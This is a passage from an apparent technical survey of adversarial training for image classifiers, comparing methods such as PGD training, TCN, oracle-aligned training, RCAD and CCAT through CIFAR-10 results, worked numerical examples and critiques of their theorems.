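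Training on the altered digits with corrected labels can also help, but only if the labels are reliable. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) started with a standard MNIST network that classified 80.0% of handmade invariance examples correctly. PGD training at 0.3 lowered this to 57.9% and raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 88.9%. When they instead mixed 500 invariance-based examples, labeled by ten people, into the PGD training, the network scored 71.0% on the handmade examples and 79.0% under PGD. When they retrained the standard network on invariance-based examples with labels from the program that generated them, its clean accuracy fell to 7.9%.

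### How the budget changes the results

Natural images show a related trade-off at smaller budgets. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at five budgets and tested each version at all five, using 20 steps of PGD. Here are the accuracies, in percent, together with those of their own network, TCN:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
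|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| PGD at 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| PGD at 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| PGD at 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |
| TCN, level matches the attack | 93.85 | 87.46 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 |
| TCN, level fixed at 0 | 93.85 | 86.60 | 74.50 | 44.93 | 11.68 |
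| TCN, level fixed at 8/255 | 87.44 | 83.73 | 79.58 | 69.80 | 45.16 |

Among the ordinary models, the best one against a given attack is nearly always the one trained at the same budget. Clean accuracy falls from 95.09% to 84.07% as the training budget rises from 0 to 8/255, and on CIFAR-100 from 75.42% to 55.62%. Perturbations of these sizes change the true label of few images, so wrong labels can't explain most of the drop. Training at 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by only two points and raises accuracy under an attack of that size by 29 points.

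Hou and Liu built the threat-conditional network (TCN) to avoid having to train a separate model for every budget. The network takes the threat level ε as an extra input. It converts ε into a list of sines and cosines, from which a small additional network computes a scale Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε) for each channel of the image features F(x):

(1 + Γ(ε)) · F(x) + B(ε)

For each training example, the software draws a perturbation budget ε at random, with extra weight on zero, attacks the image within that budget and gives ε to the network as an input. The target is always the original label. The extra parts that let one network behave differently at each budget add only 4.6% to the number of parameters.

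In their main results, Hou and Liu set the network's threat level to the attacker's true budget. Users can't do this in practice, because they don't know the budget and a small perturbation gives no visible clue to it. Hou and Liu leave estimating the threat level to future work, so for now a user has to fix a level in advance. Setting it to 0 keeps the clean accuracy of 93.85%, but accuracy drops to 11.68% under an attack at 8/255. Setting it to 8/255 keeps the robustness but lowers clean accuracy to 87.44%, which is still above the 84.07% of the ordinary model trained at that budget.

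Earlier networks of this kind also let the user choose the balance between clean and robust accuracy. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced a network that allows this at test time without retraining, and *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-Off* (2022) offered a faster version in which a user-supplied number rescales noise in the network. Both are useful when the user knows how likely an attack is.

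Stronger attacks also shrink TCN's advantage. In Hou and Liu's own AutoAttack results at 8/255, TCN scores 25.28%, compared with 31.29% for the model trained at that budget. With a larger network, the figures are 24.47% and 37.51%. These results contradict their claim that TCN matches or beats the best ordinary model against every attack and at every budget. TCN conveniently stores several trade-offs in one model, but it isn't more robust than a model trained for the largest budget.

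### Training at 16/255

Addepalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, where the original label is more often wrong. They tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255 and with GAMA and Square at 16/255. GAMA is a strong gradient-based attack. Square is the random search from AutoAttack, and they prefer it at 16/255 because its changes rarely alter what a person sees.

| Method | Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
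|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 | 26.47 |
| PGD training | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 | 32.25 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 19.27 | 27.82 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 10.10 | 18.87 |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47 | 49.87 | 19.66 | 28.51 |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.55 | 15.92 | 24.16 |
| Extended training (PGD) | 8/255, then 16/255 | 72.04 | 48.80 | 23.01 | 30.21 |
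| Oracle-aligned training | rising to 16/255 | 80.24 | 50.88 | 22.73 | 31.16 |

AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) is a version of TRADES that also shifts the network's weights in a harmful direction before each update.

With the larger budget, PGD training loses 16 points of clean accuracy but gains 11 points against GAMA and 6 against Square at 16/255. TRADES and AWP lose accuracy on every measure, including against attacks of the size they trained for.

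Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to a conflict between labels. At 16/255, an attacked frog can look partly like a deer, but training still requires the answer "frog". This probably contributes, but the table suggests that using large perturbations too early in training also does. Extended training, introduced by Shaeiri and colleagues in 2020, starts at 8/255 and uses 16/255 only for the last five passes through the data. It ends at the same perturbation size with the same kind of label, yet its clean accuracy is seven points higher than that of PGD training at 16/255 throughout.

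### Oracle-aligned adversarial training

The method in the last row of the table, oracle-aligned adversarial training (OA-AT), tries to treat oracle-invariant and oracle-sensitive pictures differently without asking anyone to label them. It builds on AWP and works as follows:

1. For the first quarter of training, the attacks stay within 4/255. After that, the budget rises steadily to 16/255.
2. Up to 12/255, the method trains the model to give attacked photos its clean prediction, as in TRADES.
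3. Beyond 12/255, it alternates between two kinds of example. For the oracle-sensitive kind, it runs PGD with a reference budget of at least 16/255 and then shrinks the change to fit the current budget. The target for the resulting photo is a mixture of the clean prediction and the prediction at the more distant point.
4. For the oracle-invariant kind, the attack raises the loss while keeping the photo perceptually similar to the original, and the target is the clean prediction.

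The mixture in the third step is

α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x_far)

where α falls from 1 to 0.8 during the last part of training. Suppose that the clean prediction for a cat photo is 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for truck, and that the prediction at the distant point is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. With α = 0.8, the target becomes 0.715, 0.231 and 0.054. The answer is still "cat", but the model may become less sure as the photo begins to look like a dog.

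The fourth step measures similarity with LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the responses they produce inside a neural network. A standard AlexNet, the usual choice of network, could not separate oracle-invariant from oracle-sensitive changes. An adversarially trained network could, so the method computes LPIPS using a running average of the model's own weights.

OA-AT has a clean accuracy of 80.24%, about the same as AWP trained at 8/255. It is 1.0 point more accurate than AWP under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 2.7 points more accurate under Square at 16/255. With a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, clean accuracy is again nearly equal (85.32% and 85.36%), while accuracy under AutoAttack is 58.04% for OA-AT and 56.17% for AWP. The gains over AWP are larger on high-contrast images, where changes of this size are less likely to alter the true label.

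Most of the improvement in clean accuracy comes from raising the budget gradually, and the rest comes from treating the two kinds of example differently. Addepalli and colleagues tested versions with some parts removed. With the budget fixed at 16/255 and neither the mixed target nor the perceptual term, clean accuracy was 71.64%. Raising the budget gradually increased it to 77.16%. Adding the two oracle-specific parts, the mixed target and the perceptual term, increased it to 80.24% but slightly lowered accuracy at 16/255, from 24.93% to 22.73% under GAMA and from 32.01% to 31.16% under Square.

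The original aim was for the model to change its answer when, and only when, people would change theirs. Addepalli and colleagues tested only whether it keeps its answer when people would keep theirs, because testing the rest would require people to label the attacked pictures. Training uses the model's own predictions in place of people's judgements, and no experiment measures how often the two agree at 16/255.

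The 8/255 budget has remained common since then. Bartoldson and colleagues proposed removing invalid pictures from the benchmark at that budget, and possibly from training too. Hou and Liu's grid stops at 8/255 and uses the original label throughout. Other researchers have kept the budget and changed the label.

### Finer labels or lower confidence

If the original label is wrong or doubtful at some training points, a developer can try to supply a more accurate one. For example, if 70 out of 100 people call an adversarially altered picture a frog and 30 call it a deer, the new label could give frog a probability of 0.7 and deer 0.3. This approach assumes that a meaningful distribution of labels exists for the altered picture and that a person or model can estimate it.

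Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that copying a clean picture's label to its perturbed version creates label noise, meaning that some training labels are wrong. In their simplest example, an attack lowers the true label's probability from 1 to 0.9, so the copied label is wrong for about 10% of such pictures. Under certain assumptions about the classifier, they prove a lower bound on the noise. The bound's leading term grows with the perturbation budget and with the ambiguity of the clean pictures.

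They use this to explain robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall partway through adversarial training. As evidence, they ran standard training on a fixed set of CIFAR-10 images attacked in advance at 16/255, and accuracy again fell late in training. It didn't fall when they replaced the attack with random noise of 80/255. The size of the change alone therefore can't explain the effect, which fits the view that attacks do more than random noise to make the original label wrong.

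As a remedy, Dong and colleagues adjust the confidence of an adversarially trained model's predictions and mix them with the original label to make a new target. *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (2023) instead groups adversarial examples by their distance from the clean image and uses attacked validation images to learn a label for each group. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, lists several other methods with softer labels, most of which rely on a second model or on the model's own earlier predictions. None of these labels come from a person looking at the altered image. If the model that supplies the labels is too invariant, they will repeat the mistake they are meant to correct.

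The other response, which RCAD and CCAT take, is to lower the model's confidence without deciding which label is right. The CCAT paper gives the example of two points with different labels that lie within ε of each other, so no model can predict each point's label everywhere within ε of it. This approach needs neither labels for the altered images nor a model to estimate them.

However, equal probabilities are usually wrong as an estimate of the true label. A cat that is still recognisable after a visible change should be labelled "cat", and one that an attack has turned into a convincing dog should be labelled "dog". Even for a picture halfway between a frog and a deer, equal probabilities on CIFAR-10 give 80% of the total to the eight classes that nobody would choose. *Soften to Defend* (2024) makes this objection to uniform label smoothing, which moves a little of the label's probability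 evenly to the other classes. It argues that a uniform distribution is unlikely to match the true one and hides which classes resemble each other, and it uses averages of the model's past predictions instead.

The objection is stronger at 8/255, where people still recognise most attacked pictures, than far from the training data, where a picture may show nothing a person could label. A developer who sets a uniform target at 8/255 gives up correct answers on recognisable pictures to get a warning that something may be wrong.

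## RCAD: maximum uncertainty after a large step

RCAD sets a uniform target only far from the training photo, where Setlur and colleagues expect the picture to resemble nothing in the training data. They designed it to raise accuracy on ordinary test images and treated resistance to attacks as secondary.

### The objective

For each training example, RCAD minimises

L(x, y) − λ · H(x + α · ∇ₓL(x, y))

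The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the clean photo. The second is the predictive entropy one step along the input gradient, which training raises because the term has a minus sign. α sets the size of the step, and λ sets how much the entropy counts. For most datasets, Setlur and colleagues used α = 0.5 and λ = 0.02. For a subset of CIFAR-100 with 2,000 training images, they used α = 1.0 and λ = 0.1.

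The algorithm is a function of five lines:

1. Take a photo, its label, α and λ as inputs.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the photo.
3. Add α times the input gradient of that loss to the photo.
4. Compute the entropy of the model's prediction at the new point.
5. Return the loss minus λ times the entropy.

Suppose the loss on the cat photo is 0.170 and the prediction at the new point is 0.2 for cat, 0.7 for dog and 0.1 for truck. The entropy there is 0.802, so the function returns 0.170 − 0.02 × 0.802 = 0.154. Equal probabilities would lower this to 0.148. Because entropy ignores the true label, training pushes "dog" down without favouring "cat" over "truck". The entropy term changes the loss by at most λ times the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 0.022 here and 0.092 for 100 classes, so fitting the clean photos remains the main task.

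RCAD takes a larger step than adversarial training with FGSM and trains toward a different target. Setlur and colleagues use a step size of about 0.5, compared with about 0.05 in the adversarial methods they test against. They then replace the perturbed image's original label with equal probabilities for all classes, arguing that nobody knows the right label for a picture so unlike the training photos and that the distribution with the highest entropy assumes the least.

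Each photo needs only one extra step, so training takes up to 30% longer than standard training. The method also works on unlabelled photos if the model's own predicted label replaces the true one in the gradient.

### How far the photo moves

The factor of ten compares step sizes, not the distances the photo moves. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a step size of 0.05 changes every colour value by 0.05, however small the gradient is. RCAD's formula uses the gradient itself, so the photo moves by α times the gradient's length. The preprint and the conference paper give the same formula and pseudocode, and neither mentions rescaling the gradient.

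This matters most for photos the model already fits well, where the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is tiny. For example, the linear classifier from the section on adversarial training, with weights (0.8, 0.6) and input (1, 0.5), gives the right label a probability of 0.750. The input gradient has length 0.250, so a step size of 0.5 moves the input by 0.125. If training multiplied both weights by ten, the probability would rise to 0.99998 and the same step size would move the input by only 0.00008.

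The generated point would then be almost identical to the training example, so the entropy term would penalize confidence on ordinary training data. With λ = 0.02, that penalty is negligible. For two classes, the combined loss is lowest at a score of about 50, where the model gives the wrong label a probability of roughly 10⁻²².

Rescaling the gradient to length 1 wouldn't produce the intended distance either. Changing every value in a 32 × 32 colour image by 0.05 moves it a Euclidean distance of 2.8, over five times as far as a step of length 0.5. Only a sign step makes 0.5 exactly ten times as far as 0.05, and on a scale from 0 to 1 it would shift every colour value by half the range. The published value of α alone therefore doesn't determine how far an image moves. Setlur and colleagues report that their generated images look very different from the originals, so the steps must have been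 long in practice, either because the networks had large gradients or because the code rescaled them.

### One step on a linear classifier

The same small classifier shows why distance matters. Suppose its first feature really predicts the label and its second is noise that matches the label in the training sample only by chance. The best weights of length 1 are then (1, 0). The example's label is +1.

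For their theory, Setlur and colleagues replace the cross-entropy with a margin loss, max(0, γ − y · score), which is zero once the score is on the correct side by at least γ. Below that margin, the input gradient for a positive example is −w, so it has length 1 whenever the weight vector w has length 1. They also replace the entropy with exp(−|score|), which is highest at the decision boundary and falls as the model becomes more confident.

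With a step size of 1.25, the input moves to

(1, 0.5) − 1.25 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0, −0.25)

The score there is −0.15 and the entropy proxy is 0.861. If the software holds the generated point fixed, the gradient of the proxy with respect to the weights is 0.861 × (0, −0.25) = (0, −0.215). A step with a learning rate of 0.5 changes the weights to (0.8, 0.492), and rescaling them to length 1 gives (0.85, 0.52). The real feature is zero at the generated point, so only the noise feature contributes to confidence there, and only its weight shrinks.

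A step size of 0.1 moves the input to (0.92, 0.44), where the score is 1.00 and comes mostly from the real feature. The gradient is now −0.368 × (0.92, 0.44), which changes the weights to (0.63, 0.52) and, after rescaling, to (0.77, 0.64). The update lowers the model's confidence mainly by reducing the weight on the real feature, even though that is the feature the model should rely on.

Other step sizes fill in the picture. The last two columns give the real feature's weight after one update, which starts at 0.800:

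| Step size | Generated point | Score there | Weight, using exp(−\|score\|) | Weight, using the entropy itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.92, 0.44) | 1.00 | 0.772 | 0.787 |
| 0.5 | (0.60, 0.20) | 0.60 | 0.759 | 0.791 |
| 1.0 | (0.20, −0.10) | 0.10 | 0.740 | 0.798 |
| 1.25 | (0.00, −0.25) | −0.15 | 0.852 | 0.802 |
| 2.5 | (−1.00, −1.00) | −1.40 | 0.818 | 0.816 |
| 5.0 | (−3.00, −2.50) | −3.90 | 0.801 | 0.805 |

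The fourth column jumps between 1.0 and 1.25 because the input crosses the decision boundary at 1.10. Just before the boundary, the model can lower its confidence by reducing the real feature's weight and increasing the noise feature's. Just after it, the opposite change lowers confidence. At 5.0, the model assigns such high probability to the wrong label that the proxy is almost flat, and the update changes very little.

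The proxy also overstates how effective RCAD is near the boundary. Setlur and colleagues justify it on the grounds that it behaves like the true entropy at large scores. For two classes, the slope of the true entropy with respect to the score is −score · p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the positive class. This slope is zero at the boundary, where the proxy's slope is steepest. Small steps do harm under both measures. With the true entropy, a step of 1.25 raises the real feature's weight only to 0.802, and a step of 2.5 does better.

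The generated point can either stay fixed during the update or move with the weights, as it does in the objective that Setlur and colleagues analyse. When it moves, a step of 1.25 raises the weight to 0.91, and a step of 0.1 still lowers it to 0.77.

### The theorem

The main theorem in the RCAD paper covers the average, which is hard to infer from a single example. In its setup, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The real feature has a normal distribution with mean βy, so β measures how far apart the two classes are. The d noise features have mean zero and don't depend on the label. In any finite sample, some of them still match the label by chance, and standard training gives them weight. This problem gets worse as the sample shrinks or the number of noise features grows.

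RCAD starts from the weights that standard training produced. It repeatedly moves them in the direction that raises the average of exp(−|score|) at the generated points, then rescales them to length 1. Only a small share of the training examples may fall short of the margin γ throughout this process.

Let V be the largest variance of the features in any direction, v the smallest and S the sum of the variances. The theorem has three conditions, in which the first and third inequalities hold up to constant factors:

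- β ≥ α ≥ max(γ, V)
- γ + c₀ · v ≥ β, for some constant c₀
- n ≥ (β² + V · log(1/δ) + S) / (γ² · erfc(Kα/√(2v))²) + log(1/δ)/ε⁴

Here n is the number of training examples, K is a constant and erfc is twice a tail probability of the normal distribution. If the conditions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of updates proportional to log(1/ε), the real feature's weight is at least √(1 − ε²) and the noise weights have a combined length of at most ε. For ε = 0.1, the real feature's weight is at least about 0.995.

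The proof first shows that the starting weights already rely partly on the real feature. With enough examples, low training error implies low test error, and no linear classifier can have low test error here without using the real feature. If the starting weights did not rely on the real feature, the adversarial direction might contain too much of it.

Setlur and colleagues then write the average objective in closed form and examine its gradient. Each update increases the real feature's weight and pushes the noise weights toward zero in proportion to their size. After rescaling, the noise weights are smaller by a constant factor. If they halved each time, six updates would take them from a length of 0.6 to below 0.01. The conditions for the argument still hold after each update, so it also applies to the next one. Finally, they show that the gradient on a large enough sample is close to the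 average gradient.

The lower limit on α rules out steps like 0.1 in the small example, which leave the real feature in place. The upper limit rules out very long steps. Setlur and colleagues explain the result by saying that most generated points lie close to the decision boundary along the real feature. But their proof covers a somewhat different situation, because it requires the average example's score to be at least K times α, with K large. An example with that score is well beyond the margin, where the margin loss has no gradient, so it doesn't move. Only examples whose noise features have pulled their scores below γ move.

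The guarantee can also require an enormous sample. The factor 1/erfc² is about 40 when Kα/√(2v) equals 1, about 46,000 when it equals 2 and about 2 billion when it equals 3. Yet Setlur and colleagues recommend the method most strongly for small datasets.

### Twenty examples

Setlur and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated training set of 20 examples with one real feature and eight noise features. The class separation β was 0.5, the real feature had a standard deviation of 0.1, each noise feature had a standard deviation of 1, and the margin γ was 2.0. They ran 100 updates of standard training and then 100 of RCAD.

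Standard training reached a test accuracy of at most 70%, and running it for longer raised only the training accuracy. RCAD with a step size of 0.7 steadily shrank the noise weights to almost zero and reached 100% test accuracy. With a step size of 0.01, RCAD made the classifier rely on noise more than standard training did.

These results match the theorem's predictions, but the simulation's parameters don't meet its conditions. The theorem requires β to be at least about as large as α, and α at least about as large as γ. The simulation reverses this order, with β = 0.5, α = 0.7 and γ = 2.0. The unspecified constants in the theorem's statement might allow ratios of this size, but the closed form in the proof requires α ≥ γ, and the proof also requires β to be several times α. With K and the hidden constants set to 1, the third condition requires more than 10²³ examples.

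RCAD's final classifier also violates the margin constraint. With all the weight on the real feature, scores are typically about 0.5 on the correct side, so every example falls short of the margin of 2.0.

The simulation is still useful evidence about the mechanism. Because the margin is so wide, nearly every example moves by the full 0.7. Once the classifier relies mostly on the real feature, a typical positive example moves along it from 0.5 to about −0.2, just past the boundary, similar to the 1.25 row of the table. RCAD can evidently remove noise features where the theorem gives no guarantee, though a single set of 20 examples is not enough to tell how often it does.

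### Two moons in 625 dimensions

A second simulation uses a neural network instead of a linear classifier. Each example starts as a two-dimensional point in one of two crescents, known as two moons, and its label identifies the crescent. Setlur and colleagues appended 623 zeros to each point, then added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to all 625 coordinates. They trained a network with 128 hidden units on 20,000 examples.

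Standard training fitted every training example but scored only 80.4% on new ones. Plotted in the two useful dimensions, its decision boundary separated the moons badly, while RCAD's followed the gap between them and gave an accuracy of 94.9%. They repeated the test with more noise and with more dimensions:

| Training | 625 dimensions, noise 0.10 | 625 dimensions, noise 0.75 | 1,000 dimensions, noise 0.10 |
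|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.4 | 77.8 | 74.3 |
| FGSM | 78.8 | 77.9 | 72.0 |
| ME-ADA | 90.9 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| RCAD | 94.9 | 89.6 | 87.1 |

ME-ADA (maximum-entropy adversarial data augmentation) searches for points near each training example where both the loss and the entropy are high, then trains on them with the original label. In the original test, it gains 10.5 points over standard training, compared with RCAD's 14.5. RCAD has the highest accuracy in all three tests, but training on well-chosen points with the original label gives most of the improvement.

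In both simulations, the researchers built the data so that the noise features carry no information about the label. For photographs, experiments are needed to determine whether an adversarial direction consists of such features.

### What adversarial directions contain

Setlur and colleagues give two reasons for taking a long step along the adversarial direction. They claim that the direction consists of noise features, and that amplifying those features makes the model unlearn them quickly. For the first claim they cite Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argues that adversarial perturbations change features that help to predict the labels of new images, which is almost the opposite.

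Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. For labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) over the data distribution is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each picture. A useful non-robust feature meets only the first condition. A noise feature meets neither, because it correlates with the label only in the training sample.

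Their experiment on CIFAR-10 went as follows:

1. They trained a standard network.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always turning one given class into another.
3. They changed the picture slightly so that the network classified it as the target class.
4. They relabelled the picture with the target class. A changed picture of a dog might now have the label "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
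5. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test set.

The new training set looks wrongly labelled to a person. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly when the targets were random and 43.7% when they were fixed, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. Guessing would give 10%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%.

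If the perturbations had contained only chance patterns from the training sample, the new network would have learned nothing useful for the test set. Ilyas and colleagues likewise conclude that non-robust features are not artefacts of overfitting to a finite sample. One objection is that the perturbations might also add a little of the target class's robust features, and a separate analysis by Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this kind in the random version. This can't easily explain the result with fixed targets, where the visible content of each picture consistently points to the wrong class, so a network that relied on it would do worse on the test set.

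Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show adversarial directions contain only useful features. They mention a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who built perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others and can't be used to train a good classifier.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced both results in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Models trained on the relabelled sets reached test accuracies of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. When the attack also had to leave the predictions of similar networks unchanged, accuracy dropped to 11.3% and 7.8%, about chance.

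They call the second kind of perturbation an adversarial bug, a weak spot of one network. To measure how common bugs are, they trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. For each successful attack, they measured how much the four networks' average prediction changed, as a fraction of the usual difference between clean pictures of the two classes. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the change was less than a tenth of that difference for 64.3% of successful attacks at 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

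Large perturbations therefore mostly change features that all five networks use. This is a problem for RCAD, which takes even larger steps. The comparison is limited, though, because Crawford and colleagues used 100 small steps towards a chosen class, while RCAD takes a single long step along a gradient computed at the original photo. The five networks also seem to have shared their training data, so they could all have learned the same noise features. Their agreement rules out only the quirks of one set of weights. Only accuracy on new test images can rule out noise features, and in the relabelling experiment it was well above chance.

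### What this means for RCAD

If adversarial directions consisted of noise features, RCAD would remove only misleading evidence. Clean accuracy should then rise, most of all with few training examples, because chance correlations between features and labels weaken as the sample grows. If the directions consisted of useful non-robust features, unlearning them would lower clean accuracy at any sample size but add some robustness. In the framework of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training has this second effect because it stops the model from relying on features that an attacker can reverse.

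RCAD raises accuracy on most image benchmarks, with larger gains on small training sets, which fits the noise account better. Together, the experiments suggest a mixture, with the share of noise depending on how much data the network was trained on. A network trained on 2,000 images has probably learned many more chance patterns than the CIFAR-10 network in the relabelling experiment, which was trained on 50,000.

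RCAD might also help without making the model unlearn anything. A neural network could keep using a useful texture in ordinary photos and become unsure only when that texture is ten times stronger than in any training image. Clean accuracy would then not have to fall, even if the adversarial direction consisted entirely of useful features. The linear theorem doesn't cover this case because a linear classifier has one weight per feature, so it can't rely on a feature at normal strength and also be unsure when that feature is exaggerated.

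To separate these explanations, one could repeat the relabelling experiment with images made by RCAD's single long step, using networks trained on 2,000 and on 50,000 images. If a new network trained on those images did no better than chance on the test set, the direction would contain little besides noise. An accuracy near 60% would mean RCAD makes the model less confident about features it should normally use.

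## CCAT: confidence that fades with distance, and the option to reject

RCAD leaves the area close to each training photo alone and aims for better predictions on ordinary pictures. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT; Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) aims to defend against attacks. A CCAT model can mislabel an attacked picture as long as its confidence is low enough for a simple rule, the reject option, to decline to answer. CCAT therefore trains the model to give low confidence inside the usual perturbation budget, where people can still recognize most pictures, and relies on the low confidence continuing at larger perturbations.

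### An attack that looks for confident mistakes

An attacker who faces a reject option gains nothing from a hesitant mistake. CCAT's attack therefore looks for the allowed change that gives some wrong class the highest probability:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ max over k ≠ y of p(k | x + δ) ]

The usual attack raises the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the true label. Suppose one change to the cat photo gives probabilities of 0.01 for cat, 0.50 for dog and 0.49 for truck, while another gives 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. The losses are 4.61 and 1.61, so the usual attack selects the first change. But a model that rejects every prediction with confidence below 0.6 would reject the first picture and label the second a dog.

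The search is PGD with a few changes. It keeps an update only if the update raised the wrong class's probability, and otherwise reduces the step size. It also uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous step's direction, and returns the best point from the whole run. On five SVHN images, Stutz and colleagues found that 40 steps of this search reached higher confidence than plain PGD, which kept overshooting.

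Starting attacks from the unmodified photo also worked well against CCAT, probably because the model's predictions are nearly flat farther from the photo, so gradients there offer little guidance. About 200 steps were enough against adversarial training, but attacks on CCAT needed up to 1,000.

### How fast the target fades

The target for an attacked photo mixes the original label with equal probabilities for all K classes:

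target = λ(δ) · (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest) + (1 − λ(δ)) · (1/K for every class)

λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ

At the photo itself, λ is 1 and the target is the original label. At the full budget, λ is 0 and the target is uniform. The power ρ sets how quickly the target changes in between, and Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10. With ten classes, the target for the true class is:

| Share of the budget used | ρ = 1 | ρ = 3 | ρ = 10 |
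|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With ρ = 10, the target confidence drops steeply even for small perturbations. The budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.03, or about 7.7 of the 255 brightness levels. If an attack changes a photo by one level, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, the target for the true class is already down to 0.32. At two levels it is 0.14.

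To meet these targets, the model has to learn to be unsure along the directions that the attack finds, not in every direction. A new photo of a cat differs from every training photo by far more than eight levels, and the model still has to label it confidently.

One training step works as follows:

1. The software draws a batch and leaves half of the photos unmodified.
2. It attacks the other half with 40 steps of the confidence attack.
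3. It measures the largest change to any colour value in each attacked photo and computes λ from it.
4. It computes the cross-entropy loss against the original labels for the clean half and against the mixed targets for the attacked half, then updates the weights.

For the three-class cat photo, an attack that used a tenth of the budget would give a target of 0.566 for cat and 0.217 each for dog and truck. Label smoothing would use one fixed target at every distance.

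### Inside the budget, and beyond it

CCAT and RCAD both use a uniform target, but RCAD applies it only after a long step, while CCAT never trains outside the budget. CCAT's target becomes uniform at the edge of the budget. Stutz and colleagues expected this to encourage low confidence beyond the edge, but the loss has no term for perturbations that large, so a model's confidence could be low at a perturbation size of 0.03 and rise again at 0.05.

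The two methods also differ in how strongly they correct confident mistakes. Suppose an attacked cat photo gets 0.998 for dog and 0.001 each for cat and truck, and the target is one third for each class. CCAT's cross-entropy has a slope of 0.665 with respect to the dog score. RCAD's entropy term has a slope of only 0.014, which is then multiplied by a weight of 0.02. CCAT's correction is therefore strongest on very confident mistakes, where RCAD's is close to zero. This suits a defence, because those are the mistakes that get past a confidence threshold.

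CCAT's stronger attack takes much more computation than RCAD's single extra step. It runs for forty steps on half of each batch, which adds an average of about twenty forward and backward passes per photo.

### Two points, one budget apart

Stutz and colleagues proved that CCAT can avoid errors that adversarial training can't. Their example has two inputs, x = 0 with label 2 and x = ε with label 1. An attacker who can change x by up to ε can turn either input into the other. A share p₀ of the data, say 0.7, is at x = 0.

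Let a be the model's probability for class 2 at x = 0, and b its probability for class 2 at x = ε. Adversarial training counts each input at whichever of the two places is worse for its label, so the loss is

−0.7 · log min(a, b) − 0.3 · log(1 − max(a, b))

Any gap between a and b makes this larger. The best choice is a = b = 0.7, so the model predicts "2" everywhere and gets 30% of clean inputs wrong. Making half of each batch clean doesn't change the result. In general, the error is the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₀.

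Under CCAT, the attacked inputs have uniform targets because they have moved by the full budget. At x = 0, the training data combine clean inputs with label 2 (weight 0.7) and attacked inputs with a target of one half for each class (weight 0.3). The loss is lowest when class 2 has probability 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. At x = ε, the clean inputs have label 1 and weight 0.3, and the attacked ones have weight 0.7, so the loss is lowest when class 1 has probability 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65. The clean error is zero because the correct class has the higher probability at both points.

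The target doesn't have to be exactly uniform at ε. CCAT makes no errors as long as

λ(ε) < min( p₀ / (1 − p₀), (1 − p₀) / p₀ )

which is 0.43 here. With λ(ε) = 0.5, class 1 would get only 0.475 at x = ε, and the model would again be wrong on 30% of inputs.

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* concludes from this that CCAT improves accuracy "while preserving robustness", but the example supports only the claim about accuracy. An attacker can move the input at x = 0 to x = ε, where the CCAT model predicts "1" with a confidence of 0.65. The model has the same confidence on the clean input at x = ε, so no confidence threshold can reject the attacked input and accept the clean one.

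Scored against the original labels, CCAT is wrong on every input under attack, while the adversarially trained model is wrong on 30%. But the correct label at x = ε is 1, so the attack changes the true label and the usual score counts the right answer as an error. The proposition therefore doesn't cover attacks that leave the true label unchanged.

### The threshold and the error it leaves

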